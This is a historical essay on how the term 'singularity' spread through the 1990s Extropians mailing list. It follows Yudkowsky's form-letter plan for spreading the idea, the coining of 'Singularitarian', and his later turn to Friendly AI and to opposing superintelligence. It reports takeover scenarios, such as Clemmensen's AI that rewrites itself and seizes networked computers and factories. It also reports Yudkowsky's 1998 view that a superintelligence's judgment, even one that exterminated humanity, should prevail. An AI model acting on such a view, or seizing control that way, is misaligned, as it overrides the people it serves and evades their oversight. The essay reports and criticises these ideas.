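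Under that rule against copying, members could talk about the singularity with one another but could not forward the discussion to a friend or post it to a newsgroup. In those years the word more likely spread through the magazine, the fiction and Vinge's essay. Vinge also published a slightly changed version of the essay in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, so people without internet access could read it.

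The word's spread on Usenet is harder to judge because servers routinely deleted old messages to make room for new ones, and much of the surviving record from the early 1990s depends on what individuals happened to keep. The Extropians' FAQ refers readers to the newsgroup sci.nanotech, and Vinge's notice allowed anyone to post his essay to such a group. Usenet is therefore a plausible route, but this evidence does not show how many people there used the word before 1996.

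Volunteers have since restored part of the record. Deku-shrub (2017) pieced together most issues of the magazine in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, and a reader then offered scans of seven more, which would leave only issue 2 missing. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* made about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors searchable, covering roughly eight years from 1996.

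Counting the threads with "singularity" in the subject line each year is an unreliable way to measure the word's rise, because subject lines can badly undercount a topic. The Extropians list's most revealing discussion of how to spread the word, for example, had the subject line "Extropian Form Letter". The list's subject index for August 2000 covers 1,633 messages, on topics from genetically modified rice to gun laws. Two subject lines contain "Singularity", one of them about the Burning Man festival, and a third contains a joking variant of "singularitarian", but a single month cannot show a trend.

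### A plan to spread the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, prompted that discussion. On 18 November 1996, he announced a web page, "Staring Into The Singularity", in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He thought it would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". The page offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

Ten days later he described the idea to a stranger. Members of the list had read a *Fortune* interview with somebody who spoke highly of nanotechnology and had debated whether to get in touch. Yudkowsky (1996) himself wrote to the person, in *Nanotechnology*, and included a six-line introduction to the singularity. It put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and computers of the time at 10^12, 100,000 times less. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years if computers double in power every eighteen months. From then on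 the computers would do the research, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and computing power would reach infinity within three years. He gave the date as approximately 2025.

He then told his correspondent that these arguments were "actually totally implausible". He pointed out that bacteria in a dish also double, yet they do not outweigh the world after four days. But he also thought the arguments were too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think.

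On 30 November another member urged the list to spread its ideas like a brushfire. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Extropian Form Letter*, answered with a practical proposal. Members should agree on an outline for a letter or pamphlet, and anyone could then write it up for a different publication. It should promote the singularity and not the Extropians, because the "Singularity meme" was "smaller, slimmer, less vulnerable" and easier to remember. (A meme, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's sense, is an idea that copies itself from person to person much as a gene copies itself between generations.)

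The working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." Yudkowsky meant the end of history to grab attention, the date to make the matter seem pressing, and the condition to set it apart from religious prophecy and from what he called tired doomsday memes, such as the greenhouse effect. Later that day he gave a reason for each of his fifteen steps.

| Step | Content | His reason for including it |
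|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computers double in power every two subjective years | The easiest argument to understand |
| 2 | Intelligence that amplifies itself | Also easy, and gives the flavour of the idea |
| 3 | Definition of "Singularity" | A snappy name and a simple definition help a meme |
| 4 | Is it a good thing? | Readers first ask whether it will affect them |
| 5 | People who expect doom | The instinctive reaction, possibly correct, and a threat holds attention |
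| 6 | People who expect uploading | Calms that reaction and makes the prospect attractive |
| 7 | Introduction to nanotechnology | May be the best way to convey the upheaval |
| 8 | Nanotechnology is near | Short-term threats and goals get more attention |
| 9 | Nanotechnology replaces the economy | Shows that human society will be replaced |
| 10 | "Gray goo", runaway self-copying machines | Readers have a right to know, and the danger attracts notice |
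| 11 | Intelligence amplification | Essential but hard to convey |
| 12 | Its runaway feedback | The same |
| 13 | The end of human society and history | Shows that this is no petty meme |
| 14 | An interim meaning of life | A meme holds better when established ones depend on it |
| 15 | History is about to end | The message as he wanted it to spread |

Some of these steps explain the idea, while others are meant to influence how readers react to it. Step 6, for instance, would help to prevent federal bans on nanotechnology. The date in the title is also meant to influence readers. When a member objected that nobody could be so sure of 2025, Yudkowsky replied that it could quite possibly happen before the turn of the century, and that he had said so on his web page.

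He was just as deliberate about what to leave out. He told writers not to use the word "Extropian" unless they had to, because they were packaging the idea and "not the cult phenomenon". He left out individualism, which was central to the Extropians' politics, because nobody needed it to understand the singularity. He also left out group minds, although one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a network waking up together with its users. Writers were to cite books only when necessary, which would usually have excluded Vinge's own works, and to include a second route to the singularity only if it added something the reader needed.

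With those things gone, a reader could adopt the idea of the singularity without accepting libertarian politics or having heard of the Extropians. The cuts also removed the information a sceptic would need to check the claim. Yudkowsky wrote that the sole goal was for the meme to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP", and he asked for criticism of the order and choice of the ideas but not of the ideas themselves.

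### What the list thought of it

He got criticism of the ideas anyway. Hal Finney, who had written for *Extropy* on electronic cash, doubted every date in the outline. Finney thought AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s. He argued that uploading would require breakthroughs in many fields, and that the experiments might make conscious minds suffer. On nanotechnology, he argued that it would be very hard to build the first machine that assembles things atom by atom without already having one.

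Finney also questioned the first step. He wrote that engineers already used fast computers to design faster ones, so the feedback loop was already running, and it produced exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. He added that if everybody came to think ten times faster, progress would be ten times faster by the clock but would feel no faster to the people living through it. Yudkowsky's argument depends on progress as measured by the clock.

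The definition in step 3 was no simpler. Finney reminded Yudkowsky that the list had already discussed several. Some members meant a literally infinite rate of progress, and others meant a horizon past which earlier people could not understand events. Finney thought humanity was arguably already in the middle of a singularity by the second definition, since people from a few thousand years ago would find most modern activities incomprehensible.

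Damien Sullivan disputed even that. Posting as Twirlip of Greymist, a name adapted from a character in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he argued that a child from the ancient world, brought up today, would be no different from other modern children. He wondered whether the singularity was supposed to be incomprehensible to a human raised beyond it, and noted that two of Vinge's own stories, set after the event, have more or less ordinary people in them and that only their tools make no sense. He called the word "singularity" a "poetic term", no more rigorously accurate than "sunrise" and "sunset". The comparison is good because people use "sunrise" without trouble to describe how things look from where they stand, although the sun does not rise.

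Sullivan's other complaint was about honesty. Yudkowsky had told him, again in capitals, that the letter was "memetic engineering" and not philosophy. Sullivan replied that the people most worth reaching were the most likely to think about what they read. If they saw through the extrapolation from computer speeds, they would distrust everything after it. He also confessed to "a low-level bias toward truth and honesty".

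Yudkowsky was more receptive to advice on presentation. Kennita Watson warned that "subjective years" would need explaining and had unwanted associations that a form letter had no room to dispel. Another adviser said that most people associate endings with grief and that he should write about new beginnings. Yudkowsky agreed, though he now worried about sounding New Age. He also accepted that the letter should not dwell on losing one's body. The same adviser warned that people want to be in control, but Yudkowsky saw no way to address this "without just plain lying". He planned to write that "we" would have powers beyond "our" imagination.

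A member compared memetic engineering to sales and suggested that Yudkowsky study Hitler's propaganda as a successful example. Yudkowsky answered that a meme, unlike an ordinary product, advertises itself, so its designer shapes the content as well as the presentation. He did set one limit, saying he did not intend to put self-righteousness into the singularity meme, even if the meme died without it. But he added that if the meme was going to become self-righteous anyway, he might add a little himself to keep out worse kinds.

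The novelist Damien Broderick proposed a different name, "the Spike". He was halfway through writing a book for a general audience with the title *The Spike*, and he said the word was shorter than "singularity" and easier for people without a background in physics or mathematics. His proposal is a useful test of Yudkowsky's theory, because "the Spike" was the snappier name but lost to "singularity". When the book came out in 1997, its second page introduced the event as "a technological singularity, as it's been termed", as quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. By then "singularity" had been used in stories and essays for more than a decade, and it had the authority of a scientific term.

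Members also disagreed about where the word came from. Finney credited it to the novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky had first seen it in Vinge's note to "Bookworm, Run!", which Sullivan thought was the right source. Nobody in the exchange mentioned the 1983 *Omni* column. They had come to the word through Vinge's fiction and its accompanying notes.

On 2 December some list members lost patience with talk of the singularity. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quoted a protest by Anders Sandberg, who hated "this silly meme" and thought the singularity had no more real support than the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat. Sandberg wanted to see a well-researched paper, and later wrote a review of the growth models himself. Forste added that nobody agreed on what the singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good. Yudkowsky replied that he was calling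 for work on intelligence enhancement, which was the opposite of sitting back, and said he would now mostly read the list without posting.

The argument went on without him for a few days. Peter McCluskey and Sandberg, neither of whom had any data, differed over how the idea would affect people. McCluskey found it one of the most powerful motivators possible, since one person might make an important difference in a sudden transition. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would become passive because the responsibility would frighten them.

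The thread is the best surviving record of people planning how to spread the word, but the subject had already been coming up for some time. The public archive was then only about four months old, Finney wrote of earlier discussions of the term, and Sandberg described his outburst as "bi-monthly".

### Web pages and the newcomer's question

Personal web pages served much of the purpose intended for the form letter. One of the earliest was *Paths to the Singularity* by Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list (Clemmensen, 1996). The surviving version is dated 20 April, seven months before Yudkowsky announced his own page. It defines a singularity by the example of 1/x, but says that technical progress would not actually have one, and that growth would just become so fast that the difference did not matter.

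Clemmensen expected the decisive step to come from software spread across the internet and working with one or more people. The people would set goals and recognise patterns, and the computers would store, search and calculate. He thought a joystick, a microphone and a display in the style of the video game *Doom* would probably be enough hardware. Once such a system was slightly more inventive than any human, it would rewrite its own software and take over the internet's computers within a few hours, and gain control of factories within three weeks at most.

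Clemmensen called the outcome inevitable and argued for hurrying. If the resulting mind was bad, delay would be futile, and if it was good, people it could have saved would die during the delay. This argument holds only if nothing people do beforehand can affect which kind of mind they get. Clemmensen claimed that nothing could, but on the same page he warned that the first human collaborators might pass on a racist or fascist agenda, at least until the system outgrew it.

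A page like this could reach people who had never subscribed to anything, and a list member could answer a question by giving its address. In October 1997 a member wrote that he was confused by how others used "singularity". He had read Vinge's essay some time before and remembered nothing in it about the web becoming intelligent or humanity merging into a hive mind. Clemmensen (1997) told him that the word meant a point beyond which superintelligence makes prediction impossible, and referred him to two web pages, his own and Yudkowsky's.

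Clemmensen admitted in the same reply that he used the term "in deference to Vinge", and that even the simplest equations for the process have no mathematical singularity. He preferred to compare the process to very pure water cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until a slight disturbance turns it to ice at once. He thought the hardware for a superhuman mind was already in place or soon would be, and that the right software would be the disturbance. He kept the word because others used it, though his analogy was clearer about what was ready and what was missing.

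The question came up often enough to get an entry in the Extropians' FAQ, which gave another answer. In its account, progress speeds up because new technology supports more people, who invent more technology, but physical limits must eventually slow it down. The singularity is the time when progress is fastest, a "singular event" because it happens only once. Hibbert and colleagues give Vinge's meaning as an alternative, and observe that his horizon would recede as people approached it. Unlike the period of fastest progress, a receding horizon has no fixed place in history.

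The FAQ's most common guess for the date was about 2035. It estimated the brain's power at 10^17 bits a second, close to the figure in Yudkowsky's letter, and calculated that the computers one could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring an engineer were about 50,000 times less powerful. But it assumed that performance doubled every two years instead of every eighteen months, so closing the gap would take 32 years, several years longer than at the faster rate.

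In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson introduced an organised debate on the list with *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He wrote that the idea had been the topic of "thousands of conversations", but complained that they rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. The following year, *LIST: Singularitarians* announced a separate, specialized mailing list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about.

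These pages were easy to lose. In January 2002 Clemmensen told another mailing list that his page was gone, and Broderick, who had saved a copy, posted the whole text.

### Programmers, a newspaper and Slashdot

Between 1999 and 2001 the word reached larger audiences who had not gone looking for it. *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, used it, and Yudkowsky sent in a correction. In the summer of 2001 the *New York Times* profiled Vinge. On 2 August the user mindpixel shared the profile on Slashdot, a news site where programmers posted links and argued about them. The short summary in that post, *Vinge and the Singularity*, presented the event and the limit on prediction as one idea, describing an event in which machines suddenly exceed human intelligence "and the future becomes completely unpredictable".

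The post drew 163 comments, many of them unfriendly. One reader found it funny that someone would predict the future and then rule out further predictions. Another thought the singularity had already happened with the rise of corporations, which are immortal, pursue their own ends and have more power than any individual, although they are no smarter. A third was heartened that so many people in computing were sceptical of Vinge's "general nuttiness".

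Even hostile comments repeated the word, and its defenders promoted it more directly. A user named HiThere, who answered several of the critics, signed his messages with a warning that readers were approaching the technological singularity. He told one critic to read Vinge's non-fiction paper before judging Vinge by his novels. He could not remember the paper's address, but said readers could find it through the website of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded the year before.

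## How did the name of an event become the name of a conviction?

Mark Plus, an Extropian who liked new words, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991, about ten years before Slashdot's readers argued about Vinge. *Lexicon of Terms*, apparently a copy of the Extropy Institute's glossary, gives the original meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". The evidence for the date is thin, because the entry was probably written at least ten years after 1991. When More revised the glossary in December 2001, he mentioned "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he had not yet added.

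Mark Plus's sense of "Singularitarian" required only belief. Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who would act, and he recalled, in a remark quoted on an Alignment Forum wiki page, that he "asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word and was granted it". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology, "and who works to that end".

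After this change, the word's ending meant a person who acts, and "Singularity" meant the event itself rather than the idea of it. Yudkowsky graded the activism at 25 per cent for helping when a chance came along, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them. He admitted that for many members, activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

Two of his other conditions limited who could use the name. The event had to be a natural one that people bring about with technology, "something really cool that happens when we press a button". He expected a public movement to attract "a lot of loonies", so he wanted members who privately thought the event was also Armageddon, or humanity's moral destiny, to keep quiet about it. The event also had to include everyone. A person who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everybody else behind was not a Singularitarian,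 just as a person who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had no authority over other Singularitarians and that most of the principles were open to challenge. But he also wanted people to be able to say "Singularitarians believe". He hoped to shape the members by shaping the idea, much as he had hoped to shape the public with his 1996 form letter.

### "It happens to everyone"

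He had stated the conviction most plainly in 1998, when he was in his teens or just out of them, in a short statement for the debate that Robin Hanson organised. He promised "a few facts about the Singularity", and noted in brackets that English has no word for "informed guess".

The first fact was that "it happens to everyone and it will happen to us." Every intelligent species in the universe passes through savagery, civilisation and science, and then into a singularity, unless it dies out first, perhaps through nuclear war, runaway nanotechnology, religious riots, or putting arbitrary constraints on its AIs. One species in a thousand can stay near the threshold for a long time, but humans are too competitive to do so, and trying would only make extinction more likely.

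The second fact was speed. In the first stage, which can last a generation, minds somewhat better than human ones begin to disrupt history. Those minds then write a "seed AI", a program that improves itself, usually in less than a year. It can then become superintelligent in a fraction of a second. The third fact was that little of ordinary life survives. Yudkowsky answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

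Yudkowsky gave frequencies and typical durations, as though he had watched this happen to other species, but nobody has observed another technological species. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he made an argument that does not need such observations. He wrote that somebody will build an AI or start modifying human brains within a thousand years, whatever the safeguards, and that evolution alone would produce superintelligence in a million years. This is more plausible, but it gives no reason to expect the event in anyone's lifetime. He also conceded in that passage that he could not think of any fate for intelligent species consistent with the empty sky. If every surviving species turns into something vastly powerful, astronomers might expect to see signs of it.

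The 1998 statement also said that the singularity would be good. Yudkowsky did not know what the ultimate good was, but he thought a superintelligence would be better at working it out, more inclined to pursue it, and better equipped to achieve it. He concluded that creating one was the best goal for people who did not yet know what their goals should be. If there was a sound argument against the superintelligence's existence, he thought, it would discover that argument and stop. If it exterminated humanity, it would have reasons that people would agree with if they were intelligent enough to understand them.

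He therefore warned near the top of the statement that his first allegiance was to the singularity. He wrote that he would balance its interests against humanity's where he could. "But if it comes down to Us or Them," he added, "I'm with Them."

This reasoning requires that moral questions have true answers, that a sufficiently intelligent mind will find them, and that it will then act on them. Yudkowsky stated the first requirement openly and admitted that if morality was only a product of evolution, he "could be suicidally wrong". He gave much less attention to whether the mind would act on the answers it found. People often know what is right and do something else, and his statement does not show why a machine would be different.

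It also led him to give engineering advice that he later reversed. He thought it "a hideously bad idea" to give an AI a fixed goal such as serving humans, because the AI might change what "serve" or "humans" meant. He proposed instead an AI that would look for the right goal by reasoning and become inert if its reasoning went wrong.

His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005". He explained that 2005 was a target rather than a prediction, since the singularity would happen when people made it happen. He accepted Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030, though he would not have been surprised if the singularity came the next day. He would even have given it a 5 per cent chance of happening when the AI researcher Douglas Lenat first ran EURISKO, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb.

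His longer contribution to the same debate was more cautious. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called his conclusions "educated guesses" and described how a self-improving program might stall, possibly at about the human level, if each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last. He expected a stall to come earlier, followed by a jump well past humanity, but twice granted that Max More, who doubted the jump, "could be right". He put the upper limit for such a delay at ten years. He also considered it slightly plausible that the world is a computer simulation whose operators would not permit a singularity. That is an exception to "it happens to everyone", and it suggests that he was less certain than his short statement implied.

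### Sullivan's reply

Damien Sullivan had answered this kind of advocacy before the 1998 statement. His essay for the Extropians list disputed Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligences would have thoughts people could never grasp, and might even work out why there is something rather than nothing. In July 1998, Sullivan wrote that he had forgotten the essay but was not ashamed of it "after 2 years", which would date it to about 1996.

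Sullivan's argument that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer" comes from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer, given a description of it and enough time and memory. A person can do the same by following the rules with pencil and paper. People who expect machine intelligence generally assume that a mind is a kind of program. If they are right, a person could work through the program of a superintelligence step by step.

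On this view, a superintelligence differs from a human as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. The first holds more and runs faster, but both are computers. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan thought only faith could support the belief that anything differs from people in that way. A superintelligence might find our most advanced theorems obvious because they were built into it, but it would still be starting from truths that people had reached more slowly.

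The weak point is the step from imitating to understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a locked room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by looking up rules in books. A person who carried out a superintelligence's program by hand might be in the same position. One common reply to Searle is that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man does not, but Sullivan has to show that the person understands. Sullivan granted that some ideas might be too large for a human memory, that a full explanation could be out of date before anyone had finished working through it, and that he could not prove his case.

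Sullivan's argument was stronger when he separated prediction from imagination. Nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898, but people wrote about the future anyway, and science-fiction writers are expected to get it wrong. Vinge complained that writers could no longer imagine possibilities at all. Sullivan thought they plainly could, and that with enough attempts they might describe something close to what eventually happened, without knowing which attempt it was.

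He accepted that there could be a "practical singularity", in which beings that think a thousand times faster than people "arise and swamp us all", but he did not consider it inevitable, or even very likely. He also thought that how overwhelming it looked would depend on whether the observer kept up with the changes. Hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society are bewildered, but the people who build the new technology, and those who eagerly follow them, keep revising their picture of the world. He saw no reason why they should suddenly become unable to do so, and he thought the rest of humanity could keep up too, perhaps with better schools.

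The disagreement matters for Yudkowsky's declaration of allegiance, in which he asked people to accept in advance the judgment of a mind whose reasons they could never follow. If Sullivan was right, a superintelligence with a compelling case against humanity could explain it, and people could check it for mistakes. But they would need time to do so, and a process that takes a fraction of a second would not give them any.

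### Lists for people who had already decided

The Extropians list accommodated both men, but some members wanted to stop debating the event and start preparing for it. By 8 September 1998 Mitchell Porter had created a list called "superint", for discussing the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it. *Singularity mailing list* (den Otter, 1998) recommended another, "transtopia", to anyone interested in practical ways to "prepare for/survive the Singularity". Den Otter planned to watch the relevant technologies closely, acquire wealth "by any effective means", and use it to set up a research facility. *Transhuman Page*, a collection of links by Sandberg, includes an entry, probably from a related group, for a "Singularity Club" that offered mutual aid to "Transtopian Singularitarians".

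Yudkowsky then announced his own list in *LIST*, on 5 April 1999, with the launch set for 11 April. (The charter below the announcement says "Sunday, March 11th", but 11 March was a Thursday.) He wanted to address three complaints about the Extropians list: members rarely discussed what to do now, nobody there had the resources to do it, and too many of the posts were poor.

So he excluded "discussion of the Singularity proper". Members were not to argue about philosophy or ethics, or about whether a future was desirable in principle. They could mention an ethical principle briefly to oppose a specific plan, or suggest one as a good thing to popularize. If a member posted an article on general strategy, somebody could respond and the author could answer once. After that, they had to take the argument back to the Extropians. Anyone who wanted to write "Singularitarians believe" first had to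 win a vote with at least 80 per cent support.

Working groups have good reasons to operate this way, since people who are building something cannot reconsider every week whether to build it. But discussion of whether the singularity was desirable now belonged on a different list with different readers, and the people who might act on the answer no longer had to hear it.

Yudkowsky approved every member himself. He said that Singularitarians seemed to have plenty of brains but too little money, so he would relax the requirement of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who thought he or she might be interested. Poor enthusiasts had to meet the strictest standards of conviction.

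In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build the kind of self-improving AI he had been writing about. The SL4 mailing list had started a few months earlier. Its name is short for "shock level 4", from a scale he had devised for how much of the future a person can contemplate without alarm. A person at level 0 is comfortable with ordinary modern technology, and one at level 1 with virtual reality and living to a hundred. Level 2 adds medical immortality and travel between the planets, and level 3 adds nanotechnology, human-level AI and uploading. People at level 4 are comfortable with the singularity and the disappearance of life as they know it.

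The scale can help a speaker, who may lose an audience by describing something several levels beyond what it is used to. But it also treats disagreement as a lack of courage. It has no level for someone like Sullivan, who had thought carefully about superintelligence, was not shocked by it, and doubted some of what people said about it.

Gordon Worley edited *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated document for newcomers. Worley told scared readers that they were probably feeling "mild future shock" and that it should pass, and advised those with serious worries to work on safer versions of the technology instead of trying to block the project. The FAQ was meant to find the few people who could help, in the hope that one of them would write part of the AI, whereas the form letter had aimed to persuade everyone.

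Yudkowsky's definition did not last outside these circles. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, others later used the word for anyone who predicts a singularity, which is nearly what Plus had meant. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Even the prediction became vague. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with roots in transhumanism, describes a survey that asked whether new technologies would cause abrupt, worldwide social change by 2050. Only 52 per cent of those who supported singularitarianism agreed, compared with 31 per cent of everyone else. Nearly half of the supporters, then, either expected the event later or expected something less abrupt.

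### Why work for something inevitable?

If the singularity is inevitable, people need a reason to work on it other than making it happen. Worley wrote that Singularitarians considered it inevitable and therefore concentrated on making it safe. Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a fated event in the *Principles*. He wrote that something that happens regardless of what people do is destiny, whereas people would have to cause the singularity.

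The two positions are closer than they seem, because both writers thought the event depended on conditions. Worley added that if it had not happened by 2030, a disaster had probably delayed it for a very long time or prevented it permanently. The 1998 statement allowed that a species might die first. "Inevitable" in these texts means that a civilisation will reach the event if it survives and keeps its technology, and people can influence whether it meets those conditions.

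One is the date. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky noted that 150,000 people die every day, which is about 55 million a year. If a superintelligence could end death, its arriving a year earlier would save about that many lives. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he didn't want them to die. But this calculation includes only the benefits of hurrying. If hurrying also makes it more likely that the event kills everyone, even a small increase in that risk can outweigh the lives saved. With eight billion people alive, an extra one-in-a-hundred chance would mean 80 million deaths on average.

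Yudkowsky also wanted to hurry so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology. He expected that somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he thought nanotechnology would lead to a very short worldwide war. A superintelligence could at least have a conscience. This is a better reason to hurry than the death toll, because here delay has a danger of its own. But it depends on his forecast about nanotechnology, and someone who thought AI was the more dangerous of the two would have reason to favor the opposite policy.

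He saw that difficulty and used it to argue against banning either technology. He reasoned that for every person who feared nanotechnology and trusted AI, somebody else probably felt the reverse, and that if each tried to stop the other, people with less foresight would end up in charge. He also thought that a ban in the democracies would hand the technology to terrorists and rogue states, and that politicians who regulated nanotechnology would soon regulate AI. He favoured stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons, but called suppressing their development "suicide".

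People also disagreed about whether it mattered who built AI first. It clearly mattered to den Otter, who planned to own the laboratory. Yudkowsky answered that the forces involved would be so large that differences between human groups "wouldn't raise a blip". Singularitarians could believe that the first group to build AI would control the universe, as long as they were willing to let another Singularitarian be first. This made cooperation easier, but it depended on believing that the builder's intentions would not affect what the machine did.

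Safety is the answer that fits worst with the 1998 statement. If a superintelligence will discover what is right and do it, there is nothing to make safe, and people need only survive until then and hurry. Worley no longer relied on that belief, and wrote that an AI built at the time would very probably turn out hostile, stupid or evil. The remedy was more research, which would bring the event closer and also make it safer, so there was no reason to delay. This works only if safety research keeps pace with everything else. If making a machine safe takes longer than making it powerful, somebody has to choose between "as soon as possible" and "as safely as possible".

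### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Within about eight months of founding the Institute, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that great intelligence would automatically bring benevolence. He turned to "Friendly AI", his name for both the problem of designing an AI whose goals are good for people and the kind of AI that would result. In 1998 he had advised almost the opposite, warning against programming any goals into an AI.

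The *Principles*, as revised in April 2001, show Yudkowsky partway through the change. He wrote that he had once been sure superintelligent meant super-ethical, and he still marked this as "probably true". But he now marked it as "unknown" whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human being. The same edition still says that even if every possible superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating one might be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying for something better is less pointless than dying of old age.

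In a series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in the autumn of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that he had first worked on an AI's goals only as a backup, for the unlikely case that there was no objective meaning of life for the AI to find. That work eventually convinced him that his original plan was wrong. He concluded that the kind of AI he had wanted to build in the 1990s would not have discovered the good and pursued it, and that it could have killed everyone if he had had the money and skill to build it.

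He still thought then that somebody should build a superintelligence, once they knew how to do it safely. By 2025 he wanted nobody to build one for the foreseeable future. That year he and Nate Soares, president of the former Singularity Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AIs without being able to choose or predict what the AIs will want, that those wants are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and that people would not survive a superintelligence that acted on them. Critics have objected that the book supports this with parables and invented scenarios instead of citing experiments on existing models. He is about as confident as he was in 1998, though he has reversed his view of the outcome.

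Soares and Yudkowsky call for an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence, with monitoring of the large collections of specialised chips it requires. In 2000 Yudkowsky had assumed, as Vinge had in 1993, that a ban would only move the research to somebody less scrupulous. Monitoring the chips is meant to prevent this, because few companies can make them and a large data centre is hard to hide. It would be less effective if new methods made it possible to build a superintelligence with much less hardware. Vinge had written that the singularity will happen if it can, and Yudkowsky, who still believes it can, is now trying to prevent it.

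## What happened when the Extropians list tested the concept in 1998?

Yudkowsky's 1998 statement was one of the comments that Robin Hanson collected. Hanson asked everyone to discuss only Vinge's version of the idea, to keep the debate from wandering as earlier ones had. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people, including himself, and that thirteen commented. Vinge replied to their comments, and the Extropians list held an open discussion from 6 to 20 September 1998.

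Those who stayed silent included I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Gunther Stent, whose idea of an end to progress Vinge had borrowed. Most of those who wrote were transhumanists or science-fiction writers who already took the idea seriously. Vinge noticed that these critics mostly doubted his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people in his past conversations had mostly doubted that a machine could ever equal a human mind. The exercise is therefore good evidence of what sympathetic readers found weak, but we can learn little from it about what AI researchers thought.

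### Taking the word apart

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found at least three separate things that "the singularity" could mean:

- Verticality is a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman AI.
- Unpredictability is a time beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. If superhuman AI arrives and technology advances rapidly, but people foresaw the results quite well, then either there was no singularity or Vinge described it wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would not argue while meaning different things. Yudkowsky later split the subject in a similar way when he compared three ideas, which the LessWrong Wiki presents as three "schools".

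Bostrom particularly disliked unpredictability as part of the definition. Taken literally, it means that nobody can know anything about the period. Nobody could then tell which present actions would help the singularity go well, so nobody would have a reason to try. He thought some things were predictable, such as a superintelligence spreading through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that one could forecast the outcome from the values of the superintelligence's builders, because it would be powerful enough to make the world fit them. He could imagine a superintelligence that only wanted to turn the universe into park benches, but not why anybody would choose to build one. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right that developers cannot choose what their AIs will want, knowing the builders' values does little to predict the outcome.

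Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, also found three hypotheses in Vinge's position, but divided it differently. One was that AIs would come to dominate every area of life in which people care about being on top. Another was that nobody could make predictions beyond that point. The last, which he called "defeatist", was that technology will achieve whatever physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict it.

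Nielsen thought the claim about dominance was highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, and he pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never stood for president. One could call either humans or bacteria the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly occupy different niches. Prediction does not require certainty. Nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the evidence made it very likely. Physics also limits what any mind can do. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. That limit would apply to a superintelligence too, and people found it without knowing anything about superintelligences.

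Damien Broderick brought Anders Sandberg's classification into the debate by quoting it in his comment. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprints both men's contributions along with six others. Sandberg distinguished between a "Transcension", in which people become something completely different and unknowable; an "Inflexion Point", where progress is fastest and starts to slow; and a "Wall" or prediction horizon, after which things get too strange to follow. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it was so overwhelming. He complained that many discussions ended with somebody declaring that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end one by appealing to the will of God.

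But that declaration is really a statement of the Wall. A person could expect humans to become something very different and still try to work out what they would become. Broderick saw the resemblance between the Wall and the Transcension and attributed it to ignorance. He took the Wall to describe what people can see now, and the Transcension to be a claim about what will happen.

### Do improvements get harder as fast as minds get better?

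Hanson found two essential claims in Vinge's writing. The first was that smarter beings produce still smarter ones faster. The second was that posthumans, beings who have gone beyond human limits, would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

He described how people often imagine the runaway. An engineer makes itself 1 per cent smarter, which lets it make the next improvement slightly faster. If each step makes the engineer 1 per cent more productive and every step is equally hard, the second step takes 1/1.01 of the first step's time, the third takes 1/1.01², and so on. The sum 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + ... is 101, so if the first step takes a week, the engineer completes infinitely many steps in 101 weeks, or just under two years.

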